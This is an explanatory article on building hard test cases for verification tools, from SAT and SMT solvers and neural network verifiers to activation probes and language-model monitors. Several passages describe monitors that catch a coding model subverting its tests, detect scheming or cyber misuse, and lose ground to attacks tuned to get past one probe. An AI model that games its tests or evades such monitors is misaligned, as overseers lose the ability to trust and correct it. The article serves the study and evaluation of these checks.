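# Hard test cases for AI verification and monitoring tools

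## What the tools claim and how their answers can be checked

Verification and monitoring tools are programs that check other systems for faults. Some look for a mathematical proof that a fault cannot occur in software, a cloud configuration or a neural network. Others watch an AI model at work and raise an alarm when it seems to misbehave or help someone do harm. Engineers test these tools with questions called instances, such as a formula, a network with a property to prove, or a transcript of an AI agent's work. An instance's ground truth is the correct answer, known independently of the tool under test. An instance is hard for a given tool if the tool answers wrongly, gives no answer in time, or is right only by luck. Instances whose answers are easy to know tend to be easy for the tool too, so researchers have worked to build or find hard ones.

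### Four kinds of tool

A SAT solver takes a formula with true-or-false variables and looks for values that make the whole formula true. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver does the same for formulas that also contain integers, real numbers, strings or functions. Amazon uses SMT solvers to check whether the access policy on a customer's cloud storage lets the public in. *A billion SMT queries a day* (Rungta, 2022) describes the service, Zelkova, which turns the policy and the question into a formula and sends it to several solvers at once. If the formula describes a stranger's request that the policy would allow, values that make it true give an example of such a request, and "unsatisfiable" means that no such request exists.

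The SAT Competition's *Output Format*, the rules page for a contest between solvers, defines the two answers. SATISFIABLE means that the solver has found a model, an assignment that makes the formula true. UNSATISFIABLE means that it has a proof that no model exists. Anyone can check a model by putting its values into the formula. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) points out that an UNSATISFIABLE answer leaves nothing to inspect. Security work relies on this answer to show that no attack path exists or that no input violates the policy.

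A neural network verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a property of the outputs. Suppose that a network reads handwritten digits and somebody shows it a picture of a 7. Would any picture whose pixels each differ from this one by at most some small amount ε get a different label? Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, write the question as

∀x ∈ C, h(x) > 0

where C is the set of permitted pictures and h(x) is the network's score for "7" minus its highest score for any other digit. A picture in C with h(x) ≤ 0 is a counterexample. "Verified" is a claim about every picture in C, far more of them than anyone could try. The vocabulary takes some getting used to: in the field's yearly competition, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain, the specification describes the counterexample.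 SAT therefore means that a violation exists, and UNSAT means that the tool has proved the property.

Probes promise much less. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally for each token (a word or piece of a word). Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks in what users send to Google's Gemini model, and Google has since put such probes into service. The simplest kind multiplies each token's activations x₁, …, xₙ by learned weights w, averages the results and squeezes the average into a number between 0 and 1:

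score = σ( (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ + b )

Here b is a learned offset and σ is the squeezing function. The probe raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold τ. No alarm means only that the score did not exceed τ.

A monitor is any system that flags misbehaviour from a model's activations, reasoning, outputs or actions. A probe can serve as one, but the monitor is often a second language model that reads a transcript. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) defines a monitor as a language model plus a prompt, which together return a suspicion score from 1 to 10. If the model refuses or returns no usable score, the transcript gets a 5. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an ordinary case, in which a language model reads another model's written reasoning on coding tasks and catches it subverting the tests. Companies now combine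 the two methods. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the system the company runs on its own internal traffic, which has activation probes as its bottom layer and a model-based reviewer as the next.

### Three ways to fail

A verifier is sound if a property always holds when the verifier reports that it does. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every instance. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound. Where designers cannot have both, they usually give up completeness. For example, the proof checkers that Philipp describes may reject a correct proof, which reduces their coverage but does not make them unsound. Zhou and colleagues note that a bug in the code can make a verifier unsound even if its design is sound.

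Nobody can prove anything comparable about a probe or a text monitor, so users count its errors. A false alarm is a harmless case that the tool flags, and a miss is a harmful case that it doesn't flag. A miss corresponds to a verifier's false "verified", because both leave people unaware of a problem.

Mature tools can give wrong answers. Philipp reports one from z3, a widely used SMT solver, on a formula simple enough to solve mentally. The formula requires a set B, with members taken from 0, 1, 2 and 3, that contains 0 and whose union with itself has four members. B = {0, 1, 2, 3} meets these conditions, but z3 returned "unsatisfiable".

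More often a tool gives no answer in time. Competitions don't penalize this. In the contest that Ladner and colleagues report, a timeout scored 0 points, a correct answer 10 and an incorrect one minus 150. In use, whether a timeout does harm depends on how the system responds to it. Amazon's storage service classifies a customer's storage as public if the solver times out. When Rungta's team compared the solver CVC4 with its successor cvc5 on about 15,000 queries, with a limit of 30 seconds, the new version timed out on some that the old one had solved. An upgrade could therefore have locked people out of storage whose owner had changed nothing. Part of the cause was a single rewrite rule that cvc5 had disabled.

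The third failure is a right answer that does not carry over to new cases. A solver's proof covers only one formula, so the question for solvers is mainly whether their speed carries over, and it does so poorly. Rungta notes that two queries worded slightly differently can have wildly different run times. For probes, failing to carry over is the central worry. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, although the meaning of "cyberattack" had not changed. Such a difference between the cases a tool was built on and those it later meets is called distribution shift.

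### What a clean record is worth

If a tool has no failures in n randomly drawn cases, then with 95% confidence its failure rate is at most about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. It holds because a tool that fails on a share p of all cases has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of getting through n random cases without a failure, and this probability is 5% when p is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting operations with no complications. They credit it to the statistician Hanley and give it for n above 30.

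So 300 clean cases bound the failure rate at 1%, which is a weak bound for a heavily used tool. At a billion queries a day, the figure in Rungta's title, a 1% failure rate would mean ten million failures a day. Small samples also often miss rare faults. A tool that fails once in a thousand cases will pass all 300 randomly chosen cases about 74% of the time.

All this holds only if the tested cases are drawn from the same source and in the same way as the cases that matter, and they seldom are. Test collections are assembled from what is at hand, which is often what the developers used while building the tool. Philipp's system, which double-checks the answers of solvers, confirmed all 3,726 answers that came up in verifying 20 software packages. The rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.1%. But nine of those packages come from an earlier tutorial of Philipp's, an AI agent wrote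 eight to try out the language's features, and the other three are the system's own checkers. Philipp says that the figure does not estimate coverage for arbitrary code.

Deliberately hard instances have the opposite limitation. One failure on a hand-built formula proves that the fault exists, no matter how many other runs succeed, but it doesn't show how often users will run into it.

### Five ways to know the right answer

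Counting a tool's failures requires knowing the right answers. Software testers call the difficulty of getting them the oracle problem. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) contrasts a function that recognises leap years, where the answers are common knowledge, with most real programs, where working them out by hand takes too much effort. The answers are also hard to get in neural network verification, where the competition's organisers say they generally do not know the right answer for an instance in advance. There are five main ways to deal with this problem.

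- Plant the answer. The maker builds the instance around an answer chosen beforehand, as Zhou and colleagues did when they trained networks with hidden counterexamples. The weakness is that planted faults may not resemble the faults that arise by themselves.
- Prove it by construction. A mathematical argument settles a whole family at once, as with the pigeonhole formulas, which put n + 1 pigeons into n holes with no sharing and are therefore unsatisfiable. Such families are few and very regular, and a developer can write a special trick for each.
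- Change an instance without changing its answer. Renaming the variables of a formula cannot make it satisfiable, so if the tool's answer flips, one of its two answers is wrong. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020) proposes this way of deriving new tests from old ones. It generally takes knowledge of the problem domain, and it detects nothing when the tool is wrong both times.
- Compare tools. If two programs that should agree do not, at least one has a bug, as *Intramorphic Testing* (2022) puts the principle of differential testing. Agreement proves little, since tools can share an error, and on the hardest instances there may be only one tool with an answer.
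- Demand a certificate. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2011), in *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms*, describe algorithms that deliver, with each output, a witness that the output is correct. The user then depends on whatever program checks the witness.

Certificates come nearest to settling whether an answer is correct. For example, no values of x and y satisfy all four of these clauses: (1) x or y, (2) x or not y, (3) not x or y, (4) not x or not y. A certificate of this needs two lines. Line 5, that x is true, cites clauses 1 and 2. If x were false, y would have to be true to satisfy clause 1, and clause 2 would fail. Line 6, a contradiction, cites lines 3, 4 and 5. Since x is true, y must be true to satisfy clause 3, and clause 4 fails. A checker only has to confirm that each line follows from the lines it cites. It doesn't have to search for a proof, so it can be a program small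 enough for others to verify.

Even so, Philipp found faults in three proof checkers. One of them, lrat-check, accepted a final line with no citations, and so "verified" a refutation of a plainly satisfiable formula. The solver Sundance had a different fault. It ignored commands that withdraw earlier assumptions, so its proof was valid and a correct checker accepted it, but the proof refuted a different problem from the one Sundance was given. Rungta makes the same point about Zelkova, whose answer is correct only if the user asks the right question.

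Probes and monitors don't issue certificates, and most of the listed checks can be applied to them only as some form of planting. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes three kinds of test with known answers. Researchers can change something in the agent's surroundings, so that they know why its behaviour changed. They can set problems with only a few valid routes to a solution, which experts list beforehand. Or they can pick a reliably measurable property of the output, such as whether a coding agent cheated, and test whether the monitor predicts it. OpenAI warns that such tests may be unrealistic and that the results may not carry over to misbehaviour in real use.

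### Scores and thresholds

A probe or text monitor gives each case a numerical score, and its error counts depend on the threshold the user sets. Two measures are commonly used to summarise its performance. The first, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The second, recall at a fixed false-positive rate, is the share of harmful cases caught when the threshold is set to flag a chosen share of harmless ones.

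The two can rank tools in opposite order. In this invented example, two monitors score 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful transcripts as high, middle or low, and both score the harmless ones the same way.

| | Harmless transcripts (both monitors) | Harmful transcripts, monitor A | Harmful transcripts, monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| Middle score | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Low score | 900 | 0 | 30 |
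| AUROC | | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Recall at 1% false positives | | 10% | 70% |
| Recall at 10% false positives | | 100% | 70% |

Monitor A has the higher AUROC and catches every harmful transcript at a 10% false-alarm rate, but few owners can tolerate that rate. Among 100,000 harmless transcripts, it would produce 10,000 false alarms. A 1% rate would produce 1,000, but monitor A would then miss nine in ten harmful transcripts.

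AUROC is still useful for measuring whether a model's internal states separate lies from truth at all, which is why *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses it. The paper acknowledges that a deployed lie detector would need a strict limit on false positives. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports detection rates under a limit on false positives. With thresholds that flagged at most 5% of harmless traces, its probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, and a language model reading the text caught 72.7%.

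The 5% refers to whole traces in a validation set, while the recall counts passages in a separate test set. On other traffic, the same threshold could produce a quite different false-alarm rate. A language model produced the ground-truth labels, and it left a passage unlabelled unless every branch of its reasoning led to the same verdict. This keeps doubtful labels out of the score, but it probably also excludes some of the hardest passages.

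### Unfavourable by structure, or optimised against one tool

Some cases are hard in themselves, such as a very long prompt, a formula with no short proof, or a network whose only counterexample lies in a tiny region of the input set. People can make these cases without consulting the tool, and other tools that work in the same way will probably have trouble with them too. Somebody can also search for cases that defeat one particular tool, keeping and refining whatever gets past it. A success of this kind shows what a determined opponent could do, but it may disappear when the developers retrain the tool, and it is only weak evidence about ordinary use.

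Long prompts and attacks adapted to a probe call for different remedies. Kramár and colleagues redesigned their probes to cope with long prompts, and the new designs did better on them, but the success rate of adapted attacks did not fall significantly. The line between cases optimised to defeat a tool and other hard cases is not perfectly sharp, though. Zhou and colleagues optimised their networks so that standard search methods would overlook the planted counterexamples, but this targeted only the quick search that many verifiers run before they start on a proof. When that search finds nothing, a verifier has to attempt the proof, and any "verified" it then returns is false because a counterexample exists.

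## Formulas built to be hard for SAT solvers

Logicians wrote down inherently hard formulas long before fast solvers existed. For some of these formulas, mathematicians have proved that every solver of the standard design must take a very long time, and few other test cases have such a proof. The proof depends on what such a solver does internally, so it helps to follow one through a small formula first.

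### How a solver produces a proof

A solver's input is a list of clauses, each of which joins literals (variables or negated variables) with "or". Suppose that three pigeons have to fit into two holes, A and B, with at most one pigeon to a hole. The variable 1A stands for "pigeon 1 sits in hole A", 2B for "pigeon 2 sits in hole B", and so on. That makes six variables, and the requirement takes nine clauses:

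| Every pigeon has a hole | No two pigeons share A | No two pigeons share B |
|---|---|---|
| 1A or 1B | not 1A or not 2A | not 1B or not 2B |
| 2A or 2B | not 1A or not 3A | not 1B or not 3B |
| 3A or 3B | not 2A or not 3A | not 2B or not 3B |

The solver starts with a guess, say that 1A is true. It then propagates, which means that whenever all literals but one in a clause are false, it sets the last one to true. Pigeon 1 is in A, so 2A and 3A must be false. Pigeons 2 and 3 must then be in hole B, so 2B and 3B are true, which violates the last clause in the table. The solver works back through the clauses that forced each value, finds that the guess alone led to the conflict, and adds a new clause, "not 1A". The second round needs no guess. With 1A false, pigeon 1 is in B and pigeons 2 and 3 are both in A, which is another conflict. With no guess left to undo, the solver reports UNSATISFIABLE.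 This scheme, conflict-driven clause learning, goes back to the solver GRASP (1996), and Chaff (2001) made it much faster.

Working back from a conflict amounts to repeating one rule, called resolution. From "C or x" and "D or not x", where C and D are any further literals, it derives "C or D". The learned clause above takes four steps:

1. "not 2B or not 3B" and "3A or 3B" give "not 2B or 3A".
2. With "2A or 2B", this gives "2A or 3A".
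3. With "not 1A or not 2A", this gives "not 1A or 3A".
4. With "not 1A or not 3A", this gives "not 1A".

Six more steps of the same kind turn the second conflict into the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. A solver of this design that reports UNSATISFIABLE has therefore produced a resolution proof along the way, whatever guesses it made and in whatever order. If the shortest resolution proof of some formula is enormously long, no cleverness in guessing can save the solver. (Satisfiable formulas are different, because a lucky run of guesses can always hit a solution.)

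### Pigeonhole formulas

The same construction works for n pigeons and n − 1 holes. *The intractability of resolution* (Haken, 1985) proved that no polynomial in the length of these formulas bounds the length of their shortest resolution proofs. *A Feasibly Constructive Lower Bound for Resolution Proofs* (Cook and Pitassi, 1990) calls Haken's bound superpolynomial and credits several later authors with exponential bounds, though other writers credit Haken with the exponential bound. Worrell's lecture notes contain a proof of the exponential bound for the pigeonhole formulas themselves.

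Beame and Pitassi (1996) later gave a short argument that uses only near-solutions, in which n − 1 pigeons fill the holes and one pigeon is left over. In a near-solution, "pigeon i is not in hole j" means that some other pigeon is in hole j, so one can rewrite every clause of a proof without negations.

The first half of the argument shows that every proof contains a wide clause. A clause's count is the minimum number of "pigeon i has a hole" statements needed to derive it. A starting clause has a count of at most 1, and the final contradiction has a count of n. The count of a clause produced by a resolution step is at most the sum of the counts of the two clauses it combines, so the count cannot jump from n/3 or less to more than 2n/3. Some clause in the proof therefore has a count between n/3 and 2n/3, and such a clause has at least (n/3)(2n/3) = 2n²/9 literals.

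The second half shows that a proof must contain very many wide clauses, meaning clauses with at least n²/10 literals. There are fewer than n² possible literals, so at least one of them, say "pigeon 4 sits in hole 7", occurs in a tenth or more of the wide clauses. Putting pigeon 4 in hole 7 makes all those clauses true, so they drop out and leave a proof for one pigeon and one hole fewer. If the original proof had fewer than 2^(n/20) wide clauses, repeating this step would remove them all while about 67% of the pigeons were still unplaced. But a proof for that many pigeons must contain a clause with more than n²/10 literals, which is a contradiction.

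So the proof has at least 2^(n/20) clauses. This bound shows that proof length grows exponentially with n, but it can be small for a particular formula. At 200 pigeons, it is only 1,024 clauses. The only way to find out how long a solver takes on a formula of a given size is to run it.

### Parity formulas

Tseitin's formulas, from 1968, are older than Haken's theorem. Take a graph, put a variable on each edge and a charge of 0 or 1 on each corner, and require the variables on the edges at each corner to add up to its charge modulo 2 (so that 1 + 1 = 0). For a triangle with edges x, y and z and charges 1, 0 and 0, this gives

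x + y = 1,  y + z = 0,  z + x = 0

Adding the three equations modulo 2 gives 0 = 1, because every variable appears twice on the left and the right sides sum to 1. The same contradiction arises on any graph whose charges have an odd sum. Each equation can be written as clauses. For example, x + y = 1 becomes "x or y" and "not x or not y". A corner with d edges takes 2^(d−1) clauses.

Tseitin proved that some of these formulas need exponentially long proofs in a restricted kind of resolution, which never resolves on the same variable twice along any path through the proof. In 1987, Urquhart removed the restriction by using expanders, graphs in which every set of up to half the corners has many edges leading out of it. In an expander, a clause that captures the combined parity of a medium-sized set of corners must include many edges, so wide clauses are again unavoidable. In *Limits and Constants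 of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, Dias and Lima (2026) call expansion the common source of lower bounds for resolution.

Parity formulas also need longer proofs than pigeonhole formulas of the same size. A pigeonhole formula has about n³/2 clauses, so a proof of length 2^(cn) is exponential only in the cube root of the formula's size. For a parity formula on an expander with a fixed number of edges per vertex, the proof length is exponential in the size itself.

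### Why another method finds them easy

All of these bounds concern resolution. People and programs that can count can prove that three pigeons don't fit in two holes by adding up the variables, with true as 1 and false as 0. Each pigeon needs a hole, so the six variables add up to at least 3. For hole A, the three sharing clauses mean 1A + 2A ≤ 1, 1A + 3A ≤ 1 and 2A + 3A ≤ 1. Adding them gives 2(1A + 2A + 3A) ≤ 3, and because 1A + 2A + 3A is a whole number, it is at most 1. The same holds for B, so the total is at most 2, which contradicts the minimum of 3. The number of steps grows only polynomially with the number of pigeons.

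Solvers can also avoid this difficulty by breaking symmetries. Pigeon 1 must sit in some hole, and because the holes are interchangeable, the solver can assume it is hole A and set 1A to true. This leaves a smaller pigeonhole problem, in which the solver can do the same for pigeon 2. A solver without this step has to refute every hole for pigeon 1 separately.

Extended resolution keeps the resolution rule but allows a proof to introduce new variables as names for combinations of old ones. Haken notes in his abstract that it gives polynomial-length proofs of the pigeonhole formulas. Stephen Cook's method is to remove the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in that hole, it moves to the hole the last pigeon occupied. The new variable for "pigeon i in hole j" therefore means that i was already in j, or that i was in the last hole and the last pigeon was in j. The new variables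 describe a pigeonhole problem with one fewer pigeon and one fewer hole, and repeating the step eventually leaves two pigeons and one hole.

Dias and Lima note that Gaussian elimination solves the parity formulas even on expander graphs. To use it, a solver only has to recognise which groups of clauses encode an equation.

A quick correct answer on the pigeonhole formula for a thousand pigeons may therefore mean only that the developers built in one of these methods, and a slow answer is weak evidence of how the tool will handle formulas that come from software or access policies. Methods that can count also struggle with some formulas. *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates* (2026) proves that random formulas with clauses of about log n literals need proofs of more than polynomial size in a stronger proof system, whose lines can count modulo a prime.

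### Random formulas and the 4.27 peak

Random formulas have no pattern for a developer to exploit. A random 3-SAT formula has n variables and m clauses. Each clause contains three different variables chosen at random, each independently negated with probability 1/2. Once n is fixed, the only setting left to choose is the ratio m/n.

Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor reported in 1991 that, in several problems with no known fast general method, the hard cases cluster around a boundary where solutions suddenly stop existing. In *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992) tested random 3-SAT formulas with an older Davis–Putnam solver, which guesses values and propagates their consequences but learns nothing from conflicts. As the ratio of clauses to variables rose, the formulas went from easy to hard and back to easy, with the peak at about 4.3. With few clauses,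 there are many solutions and the solver soon finds one. With many clauses, each guess forces so many other values that contradictions appear early. Near the peak, the solver has to follow long chains of guesses before it reaches a contradiction.

Formulas away from the peak can also be hard. Gent and Walsh (1996) confirmed that formulas at the boundary are typically hard, and they also found regions where problems are usually easy but occasionally extraordinarily hard. The average run time for a sample from such a region can depend mostly on whether the sample includes one of these hard problems.

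Why is there a boundary at all? A simple calculation shows that there must be one somewhere below 5.2. Fix an assignment and draw a random clause. Of the eight ways to place the negations, exactly one makes the clause false, so the clause is true with probability 7/8. All m clauses are true with probability (7/8)^m, and since there are 2^n assignments, the expected number of solutions is

E = 2^n · (7/8)^m

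The probability of at least one solution cannot exceed E, the expected number of solutions. If m = rn, then E = (2 · (7/8)^r)^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows if r is above ln 2 / ln(8/7) ≈ 5.19. *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (Gamarnik, 2026) gives the version for clauses of any length k, with 1 − 1/2^k in place of 7/8.

The calculation overshoots because a tiny share of formulas with astronomically many solutions can raise the average. With 1,000 variables and 5,000 clauses, E is more than 100 billion, yet almost every such formula has no solution, so the whole average comes from the rare formulas that do.

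Mathematicians spent decades working from 5.19 towards the true value. *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (Vorobyev, 2026) lists earlier upper bounds of 4.506 and 4.4898, a lower bound of 3.52, and a statistical physics prediction near 4.267. Vorobyev's proof, which the proof checker Lean has verified, gradually replaces clauses with simpler constraints on single variables and tracks the smallest number of constraints an assignment can violate. A month later, *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction* (Achlioptas and Vorobyev, 2026) lowered the upper bound to 4.26678429403, the value physicists had predicted. Nobody has proved the matching lower bound for three-literal clauses, although *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k* (Ding, Sly and Sun, 2022) does so for clauses above some large length.

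Friedgut showed in 1999 that the change from "almost surely satisfiable" to "almost surely unsatisfiable" becomes abrupt as n grows, but the ratio at which it happens could still have kept shifting with n. According to Gamarnik, Carenini proved in 2026 that this ratio settles at a fixed value for every clause length, and an OpenAI model produced a second proof shortly afterwards.

Formulas above the boundary are also hard in the strong sense for solvers based on resolution. Chvátal and Szemerédi proved in 1988 that random unsatisfiable formulas at any fixed ratio of clauses to variables almost always need resolution proofs exponential in n. Formulas past the peak are therefore "easy" only in that the exponent is smaller. One can also encode the same formulas as neural networks, which makes them hard test cases for neural network verifiers.

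These formulas have a drawback as tests of correctness. Where they are hardest, a formula is about as likely to be satisfiable as not, and the only way to find out is to solve it.

### Planting a solution without giving it away

A generator can plant a solution in a random formula by choosing an assignment, drawing random clauses as before, and throwing away each clause that the assignment violates. The resulting formula looks random and is certainly satisfiable.

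Unfortunately, the resulting clauses give away information about the hidden solution. If the hidden assignment makes every variable true, the procedure discards clauses with three negations and keeps the other seven patterns, which together have 12 plain literals and 9 negated ones. Each literal therefore agrees with the hidden solution with probability 4/7, about 57%. At the peak ratio, a variable occurs about 13 times, and setting each variable to match most of its occurrences gives the hidden value for roughly seven variables in ten. This works better the more clauses there are. The same bias pushes local search, which starts from some assignment and flips one variable at a time, towards the solution.

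Planting also favours easy formulas. The procedure could have generated a formula from any of its solutions, so it picks each formula with probability proportional to its number of solutions. Naive planting therefore overrepresents the rare formulas with enormous numbers of solutions, which are the same formulas that inflate E in the calculation above.

Later generators remove the tilt in how they choose clauses. Achlioptas, Jia and Moore proposed in 2005 to hide two solutions, an assignment and its exact opposite, and to discard every clause that either of them violates. That leaves six patterns with 9 plain and 9 negated literals, so the majority vote has nothing to go on. Jia, Moore and Strain kept a single solution but made a clause less likely the more of its literals agree with it: a clause with t agreeing literals gets weight q^t, for some q below 1. The share of agreeing literals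 is exactly one half when

3q + 6q² + 3q³ = (3/2)(3q + 3q² + q³)

which simplifies to q² + q = 1, so q ≈ 0.618. With a smaller q, most literals disagree with the hidden solution, and a search that follows the majority moves away from it.

Balance alone does not make a formula hard, though. If a generator kept only the clauses in which one or three literals agree with the hidden solution, the four allowed patterns would be balanced, with 6 literals that agree and 6 that disagree. But each clause would then have an odd number of true literals, which is a parity equation, and anyone who noticed this could recover the solution by Gaussian elimination. A planted formula that resists every method tried so far may still be easy for another.

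### Small formulas that stay hard

Formulas with a planted solution test for only one kind of error. To catch a solver that accepts a formula it should reject, a tester needs unsatisfiable formulas, preferably small ones so that a developer can trace what went wrong. Ivor Spence's generator sgen1, published in 2010, produces such formulas using a counting argument. It divides 4g + 1 variables into g groups, one with five variables and the rest with four. For every three variables in the same group, it adds a clause saying that they are not all true, so at most two variables per group can be true. Then it shuffles the variables into g new groups and adds clauses saying that no three in a group are all false. At most 2g variables can therefore be true and at most 2g can be false, but there are 4g + 1 variables, so no assignment satisfies the formula.

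With g = 15, the formula has 61 variables and 132 clauses, small enough to print on a page. Because the shuffling gives the two halves different groups, the contradiction involves every variable, and no small part of the formula reveals it. If both halves used the same groups, the group of five would be contradictory by itself (at most two true and at most two false), and a solver would find the contradiction at once. At the two SAT competitions before Spence's paper, the smallest formulas that no solver could finish came from this generator. Yet a program that reasons with inequalities can refute them quickly by following the counting argument above, as it does with the pigeonhole formulas.

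### Results from 2026

The bounds on resolution proofs are theorems without assumptions, and nothing in 2026 has touched them. Statements about all possible algorithms are another matter, because these rest on conjectures. One of the main conjectures, the Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999, held that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs time at least 2^(δn) for some fixed δ > 0. In October 2026 algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, both count the solutions of a formula with clauses of fixed length in time

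2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, but only slightly. Brunner and colleagues propose falling back on the Satisfiability Hypothesis, an older conjecture from 1990. It rules out only running times of the form 2^(L^(1−ε)) for a formula of length L, and the new algorithms do not refute it. It also remains an assumption that P ≠ NP, and hence that 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm.

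The new algorithms don't use resolution, so the exponential bounds for random formulas don't apply to them. Dias and Lima explain one of OpenAI's methods with the two clauses "x or y" and "y or z". A true clause scores 1 and a false one 0. Multiplying the two scores for each of the eight assignments and adding the products gives 5, the number of solutions. The method replaces y in the second clause with the mixture (1 − T)·y + T·z, which changes the total to 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the clauses no longer share a variable, so their solutions can be counted separately and multiplied, which gives 3 × 1 = 3. The method then uses this value and the slope of −2 to recover the total of 5 at T = 0. For an unsatisfiable formula the result would be 0, and the calculation would contain no resolution proof. On sufficiently large random formulas above the boundary, such an algorithm must beat every solver that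 only learns clauses.

The algorithms' proven advantage applies only to "sufficiently large" formulas, which are far too large to arise in practice. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, notes that both refutation papers state that their algorithms are not meant to be run. Even after improving the analysis of Anthropic's algorithm for formulas with as many clauses as variables, Majdoddin found that it overtakes the best known counting methods only at about 2^420 clauses, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For random 3-SAT at the threshold, Dias and Lima calculate that OpenAI's proof guarantees no gain over trying every assignment until the number of variables, written in binary, has more than 500 billion digits.

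## How the SAT and software verification competitions choose and check their tests

Developers of SAT solvers and software verifiers compare their tools in public competitions. The organisers need tests hard enough to separate the entrants and a way to tell whether an answer is right. In the SAT Competition's Main track, solvers have to prove their answers, so the organisers can use formulas that nobody has solved before. SV-COMP, the competition for software verifiers, judges answers largely by a verdict recorded beforehand for each program.

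### Random, crafted and industrial formulas

The first SAT competition took place in Paderborn in 1992. The present series began in 2002, prompted by the clause-learning solver Chaff and by survey propagation, a new method for random formulas. Järvisalo, Le Berre and colleagues recall in *The International SAT Solver Competitions* that many solvers crashed or gave wrong answers in 2002. Ten years later, solvers hardly ever crashed, and some could run for days on one formula.

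The organisers sorted the formulas into three categories of around 300 each and gave out medals in every category. Different kinds of solver won them:

| Category | Formulas | Strongest solvers around 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Application (earlier "industrial") | Practical problems, with up to tens of millions of variables and clauses | Clause-learning solvers that simplify the formula first |
| Crafted | Small formulas, often designed to defeat solvers, and puzzles | Usually the fastest plain search, since most simplifications don't help |
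| Random | Random formulas with clauses of equal length | Local search if satisfiable, look-ahead search if unsatisfiable |

A formula's size was a poor guide to its difficulty. In 2011 the smallest crafted formula that no solver could solve had 141 variables and 292 clauses, while at least one solver solved an application formula with 10 million variables and 32 million clauses.

A single ranking of solvers would have depended heavily on the mix of formulas. *SAT Competition 2020* (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021) describes a Main track without random formulas, so a solver that excelled only at those could no longer win it. The track also excluded portfolios, which bundle solvers by different teams. In 2011 Olivier Roussel, one of the organisers, had entered a program that simply ran a few existing solvers side by side, and it did unexpectedly well though it contained no new method.

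### Formulas that the entrants bring

In 2017 the SAT Competition's organisers introduced a rule called "Bring Your Own Benchmarks". To enter the Main track, developers must supply 20 formulas that no earlier competition has used. In 2020, at least ten of these had to take a minute or more to solve with MiniSat, an older solver that many later ones build on. *Benchmarks*, the competition's 2026 call for formulas, also sets an upper limit on difficulty. At least ten formulas must take MiniSat more than a minute but be solvable by the entrant's own solver within an hour. Formulas that every solver or no solver can finish are of little use for ranking the entrants.

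For the 2020 contest, 27 authors submitted 1,260 formulas. The organisers removed every formula that MiniSat solved within ten minutes, which left 1,012. They then randomly drew up to seven satisfiable and seven unsatisfiable formulas from each author. If that gave fewer than 14, they added formulas of unknown status to make up the difference. One author had submitted 393 formulas and another 187, and each got 14 into the contest. All 40 formulas based on the puzzle game Flood-It were dropped, presumably because MiniSat had solved them. The organisers trimmed the new formulas to 300 and added 100 from earlier years. The final set had 135 satisfiable formulas, 135 unsatisfiable ones and 130 of unknown status.

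Using MiniSat as the yardstick excludes any formula that MiniSat handles well but newer solvers handle badly, even though it would be a useful test of the newer solvers.

The mix of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas also affected the ranking. A solver's score is its average over all the formulas, counting its running time in seconds for each one it solves and 10,000, twice the time limit, for each one it doesn't. The lowest score wins. Kissat-sat won in 2020 with 264 formulas solved, but Relaxed-newTech beat it on the satisfiable formulas, and a different configuration of Kissat came first on the unsatisfiable ones. Most of the gap between the four best solvers and the rest came from satisfiable formulas, so the scores would have been closer on a set with fewer of them. Because speed also counts, CMS-ccnr-lsids took third place with 248 formulas solved, ahead of a slower solver that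 solved 250. The 2026 competition kept this scoring method, with 300 to 600 formulas, according to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*.

The one-hour limit probably gives entrants a small advantage, because they bring formulas they know their own solver can finish. The 2020 cap of 14 new formulas per author kept any advantage small. In March 2026, before entries closed, SAT Competition (2026) published the script that would compile the set, which makes it harder to adjust the selection after seeing who has entered.

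### Why "unsatisfiable" came to need a proof

Under the older rules that Järvisalo and colleagues describe, the organisers disqualified a solver if its assignment did not satisfy the formula or it answered "unsatisfiable" on a formula known to be satisfiable. They could always detect a bad assignment, but they could detect a wrong "unsatisfiable" only if somebody knew a solution or another solver found one. On a formula that no other solver could finish, the wrong answer would have counted as a success.

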